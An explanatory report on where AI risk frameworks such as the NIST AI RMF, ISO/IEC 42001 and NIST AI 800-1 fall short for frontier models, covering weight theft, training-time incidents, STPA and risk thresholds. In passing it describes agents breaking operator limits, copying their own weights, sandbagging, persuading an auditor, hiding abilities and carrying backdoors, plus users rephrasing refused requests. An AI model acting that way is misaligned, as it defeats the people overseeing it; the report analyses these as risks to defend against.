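# Gaps in risk management frameworks for frontier AI models, including controls on weights and training

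## What general AI risk frameworks ask for, and why frontier models strain them

AI risk management means finding out what harm an AI system could do, deciding how much of it is tolerable, and reducing the rest. Standards bodies have written general frameworks for this, meant for every kind of AI system, from programs that sort job applications to ones that read X-rays. The best known are the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published the same year.

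A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable in existence at a given time, and it fits these frameworks badly. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, attribute this to experts having written most AI risk standards for narrow systems, before frontier models arrived. The poor fit leaves gaps, meaning risks for which a framework names no control, names one too vague to check, or names one that does not work for frontier models. A control is a specific measure that reduces a risk and that somebody can verify is in place, such as a rule that two people must approve any access to a model's files.

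### The risk management cycle

Risk management is much older than AI, and its steps are the same in a chemical plant or a public swimming pool. Ziosi and colleagues divide it into five stages. At a pool, the manager first sets the scope (the main pool during opening hours, but not the gym next door) and the criteria (a grazed knee every week is tolerable, but a drowning is not). The manager then identifies risks, such as a child slipping under unseen, a swimmer diving into the shallow end, or chlorine leaking from the store. Next, the manager analyzes the likelihood and severity of each risk and evaluates the results against the criteria. Grazed knees are acceptable but an unwatched child is not, so the manager reduces that risk with a second lifeguard and continues until the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is acceptable. The manager repeats the cycle when the town adds a slide.

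The five stages don't specify how many grazed knees the manager should accept, so a careful manager and a reckless one can both follow the method fully and end up with very different pools. The general AI frameworks also let their users decide how much risk to accept.

### Four documents and their standing

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and organisational culture. Map covers establishing what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could hurt. Measure covers testing and tracking, and Manage covers deciding what to do about the results, including whether to go ahead with the system. The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of them a sentence long. MAP 1.5, for instance, reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented."

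NIST prescribes no risk tolerance, lets organisations pick the subcategories that suit them, and warns that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". It comes closest to setting a firm limit in its guidance on unacceptable risk, which says that where severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them. NIST leaves each organisation to work out how it would recognise that it had reached this point.

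A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting or technology. NIST released one for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, on 26 July 2024. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts twelve risk areas in it and more than two hundred suggested actions, each tied back to the four functions. An unsigned online summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists the areas:

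- information that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias
- the way people and AI systems work together
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene or degrading content
- the supply chain of components

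Most of these concern what a model puts out, or what people then do with it.

ISO/IEC 42001, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets requirements for a management system, meaning the standing policies, roles, reviews and corrections through which an organisation runs its AI work. According to Dhiman, the requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and an annex adds 38 controls under nine objectives. The structure matches that of ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard that many companies already follow. An accredited body can certify an organisation, typically for three years with an annual audit. The certificate shows that a company has a working system for managing AI, but a company with a dangerous model could still hold one, because the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context,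 contract or law.

ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, is guidance that adapts ISO 31000, the general standard for managing risk in any organisation, to AI. It describes the risk management cycle in more detail than ISO/IEC 42001 does. Ziosi and colleagues class both ISO/IEC documents as mainly addressing narrow AI.

None of the four is binding by itself. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in a policy database kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes the NIST framework as non-binding and voluntary. But according to Dhiman, US agencies and procurement offices increasingly treat it as an expected baseline, and Colorado's original AI law let companies cite it or ISO/IEC 42001 in their defence until the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. Within a company, the security team often adopts ISO/IEC 42001 while risk and engineering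 staff use the NIST framework, and the lawyers work separately on binding statutes such as the EU's AI Act. Frontier developers have also published company safety frameworks, which set out which capabilities trigger which protections.

NIST's main page on its framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, carried the notice "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised" in June 2026, but no revised version had appeared by early December. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under its old name. NIST's resource site explains that the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 requires it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These deletions don't concern stolen models or training, so a revision that made only the required deletions would leave the framework's gaps in those areas.

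The title of that topic page reflects an order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions alone for now, and Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write "AI". In US documents from late 2026, "SI" therefore usually means present-day AI, not a hypothetical machine beyond all human ability.

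### How a frontier model comes into being

A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a short program that combines them with the user's input. The model's abilities are stored in the weights. These start out random. During pretraining, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text, and often images, and has it predict each next fragment. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. This can take months on many thousands of chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user wants.

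Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing software, and a grader (a person, an automatic test or another model) scores each attempt. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of these models are agents, meaning that they act through software tools. An agent's attempts are real actions, such as running commands and editing files, and it can also use a network connection if the developer has left one open. A training run is one continuous process of computing weights by either method. Developers save copies of the weights during the run.

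A developer's staff may use a model long before customers do, to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. Some models are only ever used internally. Developers usually release a model by offering access through a service, keeping the weights on computers they control. Some developers instead publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone may download.

Frontier risk management depends heavily on whether someone uses a model through a company's service or holds a copy of its weights. When people use the service, the company can log or refuse their requests, close their accounts, and fix a fault in the model for every user at once. None of these controls apply to someone with a copy of the weights, who can run the model unobserved and train it further, including to stop refusing dangerous requests. Running it requires powerful chips, which rules out some thieves.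 A theft can go unnoticed because the owner still has the original, and nobody can recall the copy.

NIST's 2023 framework lists "the exfiltration of models" through a system's endpoints, where outside users connect to it, among common security concerns. Someone already inside the company's network could steal a model without using those endpoints. NIST refers readers to its general cybersecurity guidance for protective measures.

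### Processes, outcomes and controls

Drafters of a framework can address the security of model weights by requiring a process, an outcome or a control. "Assess security risks" is a process requirement, which a developer meets by carrying out the assessment, whatever it finds. "The system is secure" is an outcome requirement. It states the actual goal, but it doesn't specify whether the system must withstand a teenager or a foreign intelligence service, and no assessor can observe security directly. "Two named people approve each access to the weights" is a control, which an assessor can test in an afternoon by trying to gain access alone.

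Most of the NIST framework is process in this sense. NIST describes outcomes, but often the outcome is only that a process took place. Under MEASURE 2.7, for example, an organisation evaluates the security and resilience of its system and documents the findings. MEASURE 2.6 goes further because the organisation demonstrates that the system it is about to deploy is safe and that the residual risk is within tolerance. That is a true outcome, although the organisation chooses the tolerance. MANAGE 2.4 comes closest to a control. It calls for working mechanisms to switch off a system whose behaviour departs from its intended use, and for people who know they are responsible for doing so. An assessor could build a test on that, but would have to make up the details, such as how quickly the system must be switched off.

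NIST had a decent reason to require processes rather than specific controls. A hospital and a bank cannot use the same list of controls, and a detailed list goes out of date. Controls can also satisfy an assessor without protecting anything, as when two approvers click "yes" without looking. Even so, theft of a particular file, such as a model's weights, is a specific risk, and a developer given only a process requirement must both devise the protections and judge whether they are adequate.

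Drafters can add detail to the general wording without replacing it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) keeps NIST's numbering and adds guidance under it for developers of the largest models. It covers protection of weights under MEASURE 2.7, where NIST has only the sentence about evaluating security. The profile comes from the University of California, Berkeley, and, like the framework it extends, is voluntary.

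### Three assumptions that frontier models strain

The general frameworks start from a product with a known intended use. Under NIST's MAP 1.1, an organisation documents the intended purposes of its system and the settings in which people will use it, and under MANAGE 1.1 it asks whether the system achieves those purposes. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, OCC (2026), still put "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use" first among the components of its framework for bank examiners. This is sensible for a bank that uses a model to detect fraud, but the developer of a frontier model cannot list its purposes this way, because the same weights can draft a contract, tutor a child or look for holes in a power company's software. NIST does tell organisations to anticipate risks beyond intended use. But Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, partly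 because what a frontier model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect. They also find that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

Much of the NIST framework focuses on deployment. The safety demonstration in MEASURE 2.6 concerns a system "to be deployed", MEASURE 2.4 covers monitoring in production, and MANAGE 4.1 covers monitoring after deployment. NIST also calls for risk management throughout a system's life and for a decision on whether development should proceed, but it offers nothing specific for the stages before deployment. Yet a frontier model's weights are worth stealing before deployment, and an agent can do damage during training. Barrett and colleagues respond by asking for a go/no-go decision before each major stage of, or investment in, development as well as deployment.

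US agencies now recognize that incidents can arise before a model is released. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. It focuses on control incidents, in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that break limits set by its operator. The agencies built the practices on existing cybersecurity guidance.

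Control incidents also strain a third assumption, that the developer keeps control of the product. A manufacturer can usually recall a faulty car, and a bank can turn off its fraud detector. NIST relies on similar powers when it calls for mechanisms to deactivate a system (MANAGE 2.4) and procedures to phase one out safely (GOVERN 1.7). The developer of a frontier model can lose these powers if an agent gets around its restrictions, if someone steals the weights, or if the developer chooses to publish them. After a theft or publication, the developer can still shut down its own servers, but that doesn't stop copies running elsewhere.

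## Checking a framework for gaps, requirement by requirement

Almost every AI risk framework has a heading for security, so having one is little evidence that following the framework would stop a particular theft. An assessor can check this by tracing one hazard (an event that could lead to harm) at a time through the text in five steps.

1. Write the list of hazards before opening the framework. An assessor who borrows the framework's own list of risks will naturally find that the framework covers all of them. Each entry needs a place and a stage. "Model theft" is too loose, because a clause about customers' access would seem to deal with it. "Someone copies the weights out of a training cluster" is tight enough.
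2. Find the clause that covers the hazard. This includes reading the scope, the definitions and any document to which the clause refers, since a promising clause may apply only to systems already in use.
3. Ask whether the clause names a control, or only an activity such as assessing or documenting.
4. Ask whether someone could test the control. It helps to write the test out in full. If the assessor has to invent a number or choose an attacker to finish writing it, the clause is too vague.
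5. Ask whether the control would work for a frontier model. The text alone can't settle this. A product recall is easy to test, and useless against weights that strangers have already copied.

If the answer at any step is no, the framework has a gap for that hazard. A gap in a framework isn't necessarily a gap in a company's security, because the company may have excellent controls that no framework required. NIST also deliberately leaves the choice of controls to its readers, so its framework will fail the third step repeatedly. The exercise is still useful because it gives a developer a list of controls to look for elsewhere.

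### One hazard, four documents

A training cluster is the set of linked computers on which a developer trains a model. Its storage holds copies of the weights saved during training. A hacker, an employee, or an AI agent acting on its own while still in training could copy one of those files and send it out over the network months before release, and the defences differ for each.

The four documents to check are the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, its Generative AI Profile, ISO/IEC 42001, and NIST's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), usually cited as NIST AI 800-1. The draft offers voluntary guidance on the deliberate misuse of powerful general-purpose models.

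| Document | Nearest wording | Does it name a control? | What could an assessor test? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | Security and resilience are "evaluated and documented" | No | Whether the evaluation exists | No control |
| Generative AI Profile | "model theft or exposure of model weights" is a threat to assess | Only "established security measures" | Nothing specific | Too vague to check |
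| ISO/IEC 42001 | "determine all controls that are necessary" | No, the company chooses | Whether the company follows its own list | No control |
| Draft NIST AI 800-1 | "implementing two-party control systems" | Yes, as an example | Whether one person alone can get access | Names a control, leaves its strength open |

The nearest clause in the NIST framework, MEASURE 2.7, covers the training cluster because a cluster has security to evaluate, but a report that the security was very poor would satisfy it. NIST's Generative AI Profile names the hazard in a suggested action under the same subcategory. The profile also has a risk area for the supply chain, but according to JD Supra's *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order*, that area concerns third-party components that enter a system without proper vetting, not theft from the system.

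Following the second step properly includes checking companion documents. JD Supra describes one that NIST issued alongside the profile, a supplement to its guidance on secure software development for people who build generative AI. The supplement includes a task on protecting weights from unauthorised access. A developer who reads only the risk framework would miss that task, so the problem is partly where NIST put its guidance.

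Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company chooses its own controls and compares them with those in the annex, none of which deals specifically with copying weights. An auditor then checks that the company uses the controls it chose. If the company decided that a password was enough to protect the weights, the auditor can verify that the password is in place. A company that also follows ISO/IEC 27001 has access controls that apply to all files, including weights. An auditor can test those too, but they were not written specifically to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a single, extremely valuable file.

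### What the misuse draft adds

The third of Draft AI 800-1's seven objectives is to protect the model from unauthorised access. NIST says this may apply at every stage of a model's life, so the training cluster is within scope. Under the first of this objective's two practices, the developer estimates how likely a theft is by considering who might want the model, whether an insider might help them, and how the company's security compares with NIST's security catalogue, SP 800-53. Where relevant, the developer also hires people to try to break in.

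The second practice is to "Maintain security practices sufficient to prevent unauthorized access." Its recommendations include limits on who inside the company can reach the weights, two-party control, and protection against the removal of large amounts of data. This last protection suits weights well because they form a very large file, all of which a thief has to get out. NIST also recommends that developers wait to develop a model that must stay secret until they have sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorised access, and that they "adjust or halt further development" if they learn that the risk has grown. None of the other three documents ties the security of the weights so directly to whether training may continue.

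The word "sufficient" is the problem, because NIST asks for security "commensurate with risk" and doesn't say which attackers the developer must be able to keep out. An assessor can test whether one person can open the weights alone, but can't derive from the draft how much traffic may leave the cluster or how skilled the people hired to attempt a break-in should be. The reference to SP 800-53 helps only a little, because that catalogue's control for approval by two people leaves the organisation to specify which actions need it. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that NIST has also begun adapting its controls to generative and agentic systems through documents called overlays.

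The fifth step reveals two gaps. Two-party control is a good defence against one dishonest employee, but it does nothing against an intruder who has taken over the machine that checks for the second approval. NIST also limits the draft to deliberate misuse and expressly excludes accidental harm, so an agent that copied its own weights out of the cluster, with no malicious person behind it, would fall largely outside the document, even though the same weights would have left the cluster.

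The draft also has weak standing. NIST released a first version in July 2024, revised it after more than 70 experts commented, and put the second version out for comment on 15 January 2025. Five days later, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had given NIST both part of its mandate and its definition of a dual-use foundation model. Comments closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no later step. The second version was still on NIST's list of current drafts on 2 March 2026, and no final version had appeared by early December.

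NIST has a more recent draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extra help that a model gives to someone attempting a task. Guidance on measuring it applies to the testing parts of AI 800-1, but not obviously to securing a cluster. Finishing AI 800-1 might matter less than it seems, since the final version would also be voluntary and a developer can already adopt two-party control from a draft.

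Commenting on the first version in *GovAI Comments on NIST AI 800 1*, Chan and Anderljung asked NIST to specify what counts as a dual-use foundation model. Without that, a developer can't tell whether the guidance applies. The second version uses the executive order's definition, which covers broadly trained models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and are good at seriously dangerous tasks or "could be easily modified" to be. A developer can easily check the parameter count, but not whether a model could be easily modified in this way.

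SIIA, a trade association for the software industry, wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" wherever it had no technical guidance for them. The label would help assessors see which practices to test and which to treat as goals, but it would also give developers an excuse to skip the labelled ones. NIST partly met this request in the second version, acknowledging in a footnote that some objectives may not be fully achievable given the state of the science.

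The NIST guide's objective on theft changed between versions. BABL AI's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* summarised the first version's objective as managing "the risks of model theft". The second version covers unauthorised access more broadly, including access to information that would let somebody recreate the model, and adds "(if necessary)". This qualifier makes sense for a developer that plans to publish the weights, but it also lets developers decide whether the objective applies to them.

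### What the Berkeley profile adds

Barrett and colleagues wrote their Berkeley profile with only the largest models in mind, so they could ask for measures that would make no sense for a hospital's scheduling software. They designed it for use with ISO/IEC 23894 as well as the NIST framework. Unlike NIST, they set a minimum, a short list of high-priority steps that every user should carry out.

Several of these steps replace an open question with an instruction. Under MAP 1.5, on risk tolerance, Barrett and colleagues tell the developer to set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks. Under GOVERN 2.1, on roles and responsibilities, they assign a task to whoever in the chain has substantially more information or ability to do it than the others. This makes it hard for a model's developer to leave the search for dangerous abilities to a small firm that builds an app on the model. They also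 want developers to track important risks that nobody can yet measure, which keeps those risks on the register.

In version 1.1, Barrett and colleagues expanded their guidance on protecting weights. Their controls for the training run include incremental scale-up, in which the developer increases model size in small steps. They also added material on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and on the possibility that a hidden backdoor may be impossible to remove from a model.

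The profile doesn't pass all five steps either. Developers are to apply the controls "as appropriate", and the profile doesn't specify the size of the increments, so an assessor would have to invent it. AI agents are on a roadmap of subjects for future versions, so the profile's coverage of control incidents is its thinnest. Barrett and colleagues published a retrospective trial of the guidance on existing models, which can show whether the instructions are usable. Evidence of whether they prevent harm would have to come from companies that have followed them, but the profile doesn't require those companies to report.

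### Three reasons a gap stays open

Who should close a gap depends on why it exists. Ziosi and colleagues offer a way to sort gaps by cause. They reviewed the literature on each of the five stages of risk management, listed the unresolved problems, and classified each as a lack of scientific or technical consensus, a conflict with established risk management, or poor implementation of what people already agree on. They also identified who is best placed to work on each problem, such as developers, regulators or standards bodies, but deliberately proposed no solutions.

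Safeguards against misuse are an example of missing consensus. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but NIST observes in AI 800-1 that a model will often comply if the user rephrases the request or adds some text. Few methods exist for judging whether such safeguards are good enough in real conditions. Research is needed before a standards body sets a pass mark, because nobody could justify one set now, and developers would spend years optimising for it.

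Established safety standards for ordinary products define risk as the probability and severity of harm, and manufacturers compare it with a limit set in advance. In AI 800-1, NIST instead looks at marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Both approaches are coherent, but they can give opposite answers. If ten developers in turn each add a little risk to a rising baseline, each can pass the marginal test while the total goes well past a fixed limit. More experiments won't resolve this conflict, so standards bodies and regulators have to choose one approach or say how the two fit together.

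Poor implementation is probably the quickest of the three to fix. Model cards and system cards, which are short documents stating what a model is for and where it fails, have been around for years, but Ziosi and colleagues report that adoption is uneven. Writing one requires no new research, but nobody checks that it gets done. An auditor, a regulator, or a customer who won't buy without one could do that.

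Mistaking one kind of gap for another is harmful. A company that calls its missing two-person rule a "research challenge" gives itself more time than it should have to fix it. If a regulator assumes a company is stalling when the measurement problem is actually unsolved, the company will fill in the required form without improving safety.

Ziosi and colleagues left monitoring, record-keeping and communication out of their classification to keep the work manageable, so it will be little help to an assessor with a question about incident logs. They also warn that a stage may have few listed problems because people have studied it less.

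### Company safety frameworks

Twelve frontier developers published their own safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, under titles such as "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". These documents go further than the general frameworks in that they cover only frontier models. In a typical framework, the company states which risks it watches for, when it would pause, and who decides.

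Capability thresholds are central to these frameworks. Each is a conditional promise that if tests show a model has reached a certain level of ability, the company will have a certain level of protection in place. For example, a company might promise that if its model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, the company will not continue until its security can withstand a well-funded criminal group. Such a promise means little unless an outsider can tell whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the protection is in place.

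In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored all twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. They work or worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. The criteria come from a risk management framework that combines practice in aviation, nuclear power and banking with newer practice in AI. Each of the 780 scores has quotations, reasons and a suggested improvement, so a company can point to the exact line it disputes.

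Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Composite of best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

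The composite score is the most useful number in the study. A company at the median could triple its score just by copying its competitors. But the imaginary company behind the composite would still miss almost half the marks, so copying alone won't be enough.

Nearly all the frameworks share three weaknesses. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks, because they work from fixed categories such as biological weapons and hacking. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often relying on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. For loss of control over a model, Stelling and colleagues found that companies typically describe research directions instead of protections.

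Oversight inside the companies is also patchy. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and only Anthropic described a similar role in detail. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Promises about major decisions, including whether to pause, tend to be qualified with "may consider" or "as appropriate", so they would fail the fourth step of a gap assessment. Some commitments had become weaker from one version to the next. Outsiders can't tell whether such a change is a sensible correction or a retreat unless there is a log of changes and the reasons for them.

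It may be unfair to judge an AI company by the standards of a nuclear power station. Reactor engineers have decades of accident records and parts with known failure rates. AI developers have neither for a new ability, and a made-up probability may be worse than admitting that the probability is unknown. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but argue that AI requires more foresight than older industries needed, since those industries learned from their accidents. Some AI harms could be irreversible, abilities can appear without warning, and a model might hide what it can do.

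That answer meets only part of the objection. A model that hides its abilities is a reason to want better risk analysis, but also a reason to doubt that methods built for pumps and valves will provide it. The scores by area suggest how far the objection applies. In risk analysis, even the composite scores just 39%, as one would expect if the science were missing. In governance, it scores 75%, while the median is 20%. Appointing a risk officer and admitting auditors requires no theory of neural networks, and a bank's way of doing it should work well enough. Missing statistics don't fully explain the low scores for risk tolerance either, because the criteria accept measurable conditions in words as well as numbers.

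A smaller reason for caution is that Siméon Campos, first author of the framework behind the criteria, is also an author of the assessment. Someone with a different view of good risk management might have weighted the criteria differently and produced a different ranking. Readers can use the published reasons to check individual scores, but those scores still depend on the choice of criteria.

The possible difference between what a company publishes and what it does is harder to get around. Stelling and colleagues list this among their limitations, and add that they scored whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company may leave strong defences out of its published framework to avoid helping attackers, while another may publish a good policy that its engineers don't follow. A score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that a company is 34% safe, or prove that Anthropic guards its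 weights better than Cohere does. An assessor would need to test the controls on site to establish that.

The written text still matters because outsiders can hold a company to it. California's SB-53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The fines also give a company's lawyers a good reason to replace "will" with "may consider", since vague commitments are very hard to violate.

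## Identifying hazards and setting the acceptable level of risk

Checking a framework for gaps requires a list of hazards. A ladder maker can derive this list from the ladder's intended use, but a frontier model has too many uses for its developer to do the same.

The same model is far more dangerous as an agent that can edit a company's code than as a chatbot. But Ziosi and colleagues find that company safety frameworks focus on a model's capabilities and give less systematic attention to how people deploy it and what it can access. Records of past incidents don't provide a full list of hazards either, since most come from voluntary reports and they over-represent events that made the news.

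Developers mostly rely on expert judgment to identify hazards. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes two starting points. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and ask how a model could help, or start from an ability and ask what somebody could do with it. They then use workshops, forecasts and tabletop exercises to fill in the path from model to harm. This is a sensible way to find the worst cases, but it depends on what the participants think of.

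### STPA, step by step

Engineers in aviation, rail and defence use a more systematic method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It starts from the losses a company wants to avoid, so it doesn't need a complete list of uses. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to an AI agent that runs experiments inside the company that built it. The agent can edit files, browse the web and handle code, some of which is secret, and nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy.

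The first step is to name the losses and hazards. Mylius examined one loss, the unauthorised loss of intellectual property. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if other conditions are bad enough. The hazard here is the agent transmitting sensitive data to outsiders. Mylius took it from a list of 18 and assumed that earlier threat modelling had produced the list, so STPA still needs experts.

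Step 2 is to draw a diagram of who controls what. It shows every person, team and program that gives orders, which STPA calls control actions, and the information that comes back to them. In this case, the diagram includes the agent's users, the team that runs its safeguards, a weaker but trusted model that monitors its work, and a human auditor.

**Step 3: ask how each order could be unsafe.** There are four questions to ask about every order. For the order to shut the agent down, they give these answers:

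| What goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the order | The agent keeps running while data leaves |
| Somebody gives it wrongly | The agent stops although no data has left |
| It comes at the wrong time | The agent keeps running for a while after an attempt to send data |
| It lasts the wrong length of time | The agent stays off long after the investigation ends |

The fourth step is to ask why the shutdown would come late. In Mylius's scenario, the safeguards team notices the attempt but leaves the agent running and watches it more closely, because the company badly wants the research finished. Mylius lists four causes, none of them faulty software: research goals conflict with security, the team wrongly believes that closer monitoring is enough, security staff lack the authority to overrule research managers, and the decision-maker underestimates the damage from a leak. The company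 could address the lack of authority by letting security staff shut down an agent without a research manager's consent. This counts as a control because an assessor could test it in a drill.

Mylius compared the results with an earlier sketch of a safety case for the same agent. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting.) The sketch would be stronger if it addressed some of the causes identified using STPA. These include the pressure on the safeguards team, an auditor whom the agent persuades to pass suspicious work, and a memory reset that fails without anyone checking.

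Mylius concludes only that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods "may" miss. Mylius did not intend the sketch to be complete, and no workshop analysed the same agent for comparison, so the study doesn't show how much a good workshop would have missed. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might work equally well. Still, STPA seems to take little effort. Mylius cites a Google pilot on the reliability of an ordinary service, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that had probably led to at least four major incidents.

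STPA gives a developer a long list of ways things can go wrong, but not how likely each one is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) treats building scenarios and estimating their likelihood and severity as two parts of the same task. The developer needs these estimates to decide which scenarios it can accept.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

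A risk threshold is a limit stated as the probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries, such as US aviation, where a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. One plane would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to reach a billion flight-hours.

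In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until any further step would cost grossly more than it is worth.

Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). These thresholds need not include a probability. They are appealing because a developer can test whether a model can find software vulnerabilities, but nobody can look up how many AI-assisted attacks on power stations to expect next year.

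Risk thresholds have advantages over capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues point out that risk thresholds for different dangers can be expressed in the same unit, such as expected deaths, so a company can notice if it tolerates far more risk from hacking than from biological weapons. Setting a risk limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, once a model is finished, that whatever risk it carries is acceptable.

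Choosing the limit is hard, and it isn't a technical question. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable frequencies ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. They think regulators are the most legitimate people to choose. The scope of the limit also matters. US rocket launches used to have a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, until the regulator replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A company that split one AI risk into three categories and gave each the full limit would triple the risk it allowed itself without appearing to change anything.

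### Linking a tolerance to capability and protection

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) try to combine the two approaches in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. The criteria on which all twelve companies scored badly for defining tolerable risk are based on this framework. The framework starts with a risk tolerance, the total level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Ideally this is a probability multiplied by a severity. If nobody can quantify the severity, the developer can describe a scenario and limit its probability, for example to a 10% chance per year that a model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.

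The developer then turns the risk tolerance into pairs of measurements. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a proxy for the danger, usually a score on a test of the model's ability. A key control indicator (KCI) is a proxy for the strength of the protections, such as how often users get past the model's refusals. If the model reaches a set KRI level, the protections must reach the KCI level paired with it.

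The risk tolerance, the key risk indicator (KRI) and the key control indicator (KCI) depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. For example, how capable a company's model is (the KRI) and how much risk the company will accept (the tolerance) determine how good its protections need to be (the KCI). Campos and colleagues note that few protections exist against the gravest risks, so in practice developers often can't strengthen their protections and have to limit the model's capabilities instead. A developer that can't reach the required KCI must pause development.

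In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must keep the model's weights at security level 3 to hold the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Level 3 is the middle of a five-level scale of protection against theft. They also compare the risk tolerance to a budget. A company that wants a better coding model can accept more cyber risk, but must then accept less risk elsewhere.

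An outsider could check compliance with a rule like that, but not with a promise to prevent "severe" harm. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models will also set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, according to its text in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). However, showing that 60% and level 3 correspond to 1% is difficult with current methods, as Campos and colleagues acknowledge.

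### A worked example

The following figures are all invented. Suppose that criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 200 times a year, that 2% of attempts succeed, and that each success does $50 million of harm. The expected harm is:

200 × 2% × $50 million = $200 million a year

Tests and expert judgement suggest that a new model would raise the success rate to 3%:

200 × 3% × $50 million = $300 million a year

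The model therefore adds $100 million in harm a year. If the tolerance is $50 million of added harm, total harm can't exceed $250 million, which is five successful attacks. The developer therefore needs protections that hold the success rate to 2.5% (five out of 200 attempts). These protections must cancel half the help that the model would give.

Developers cannot observe that 2.5% before release, so they need a KCI as a proxy, perhaps the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. Refusing half of them wouldn't be enough, because attackers rephrase refused requests and try again.

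The calculation also assumes that the number of attempts stays at 200. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success, and the harm per success. No single factor drove the increase in risk across all nine. If the new model made attacks easier and attempts rose to 240, a success rate of 2.5% would mean six successes and $300 million of harm. The model would still add the full $100 million, even though the protections had met their target. The target would have to fall to just under 2.1%.

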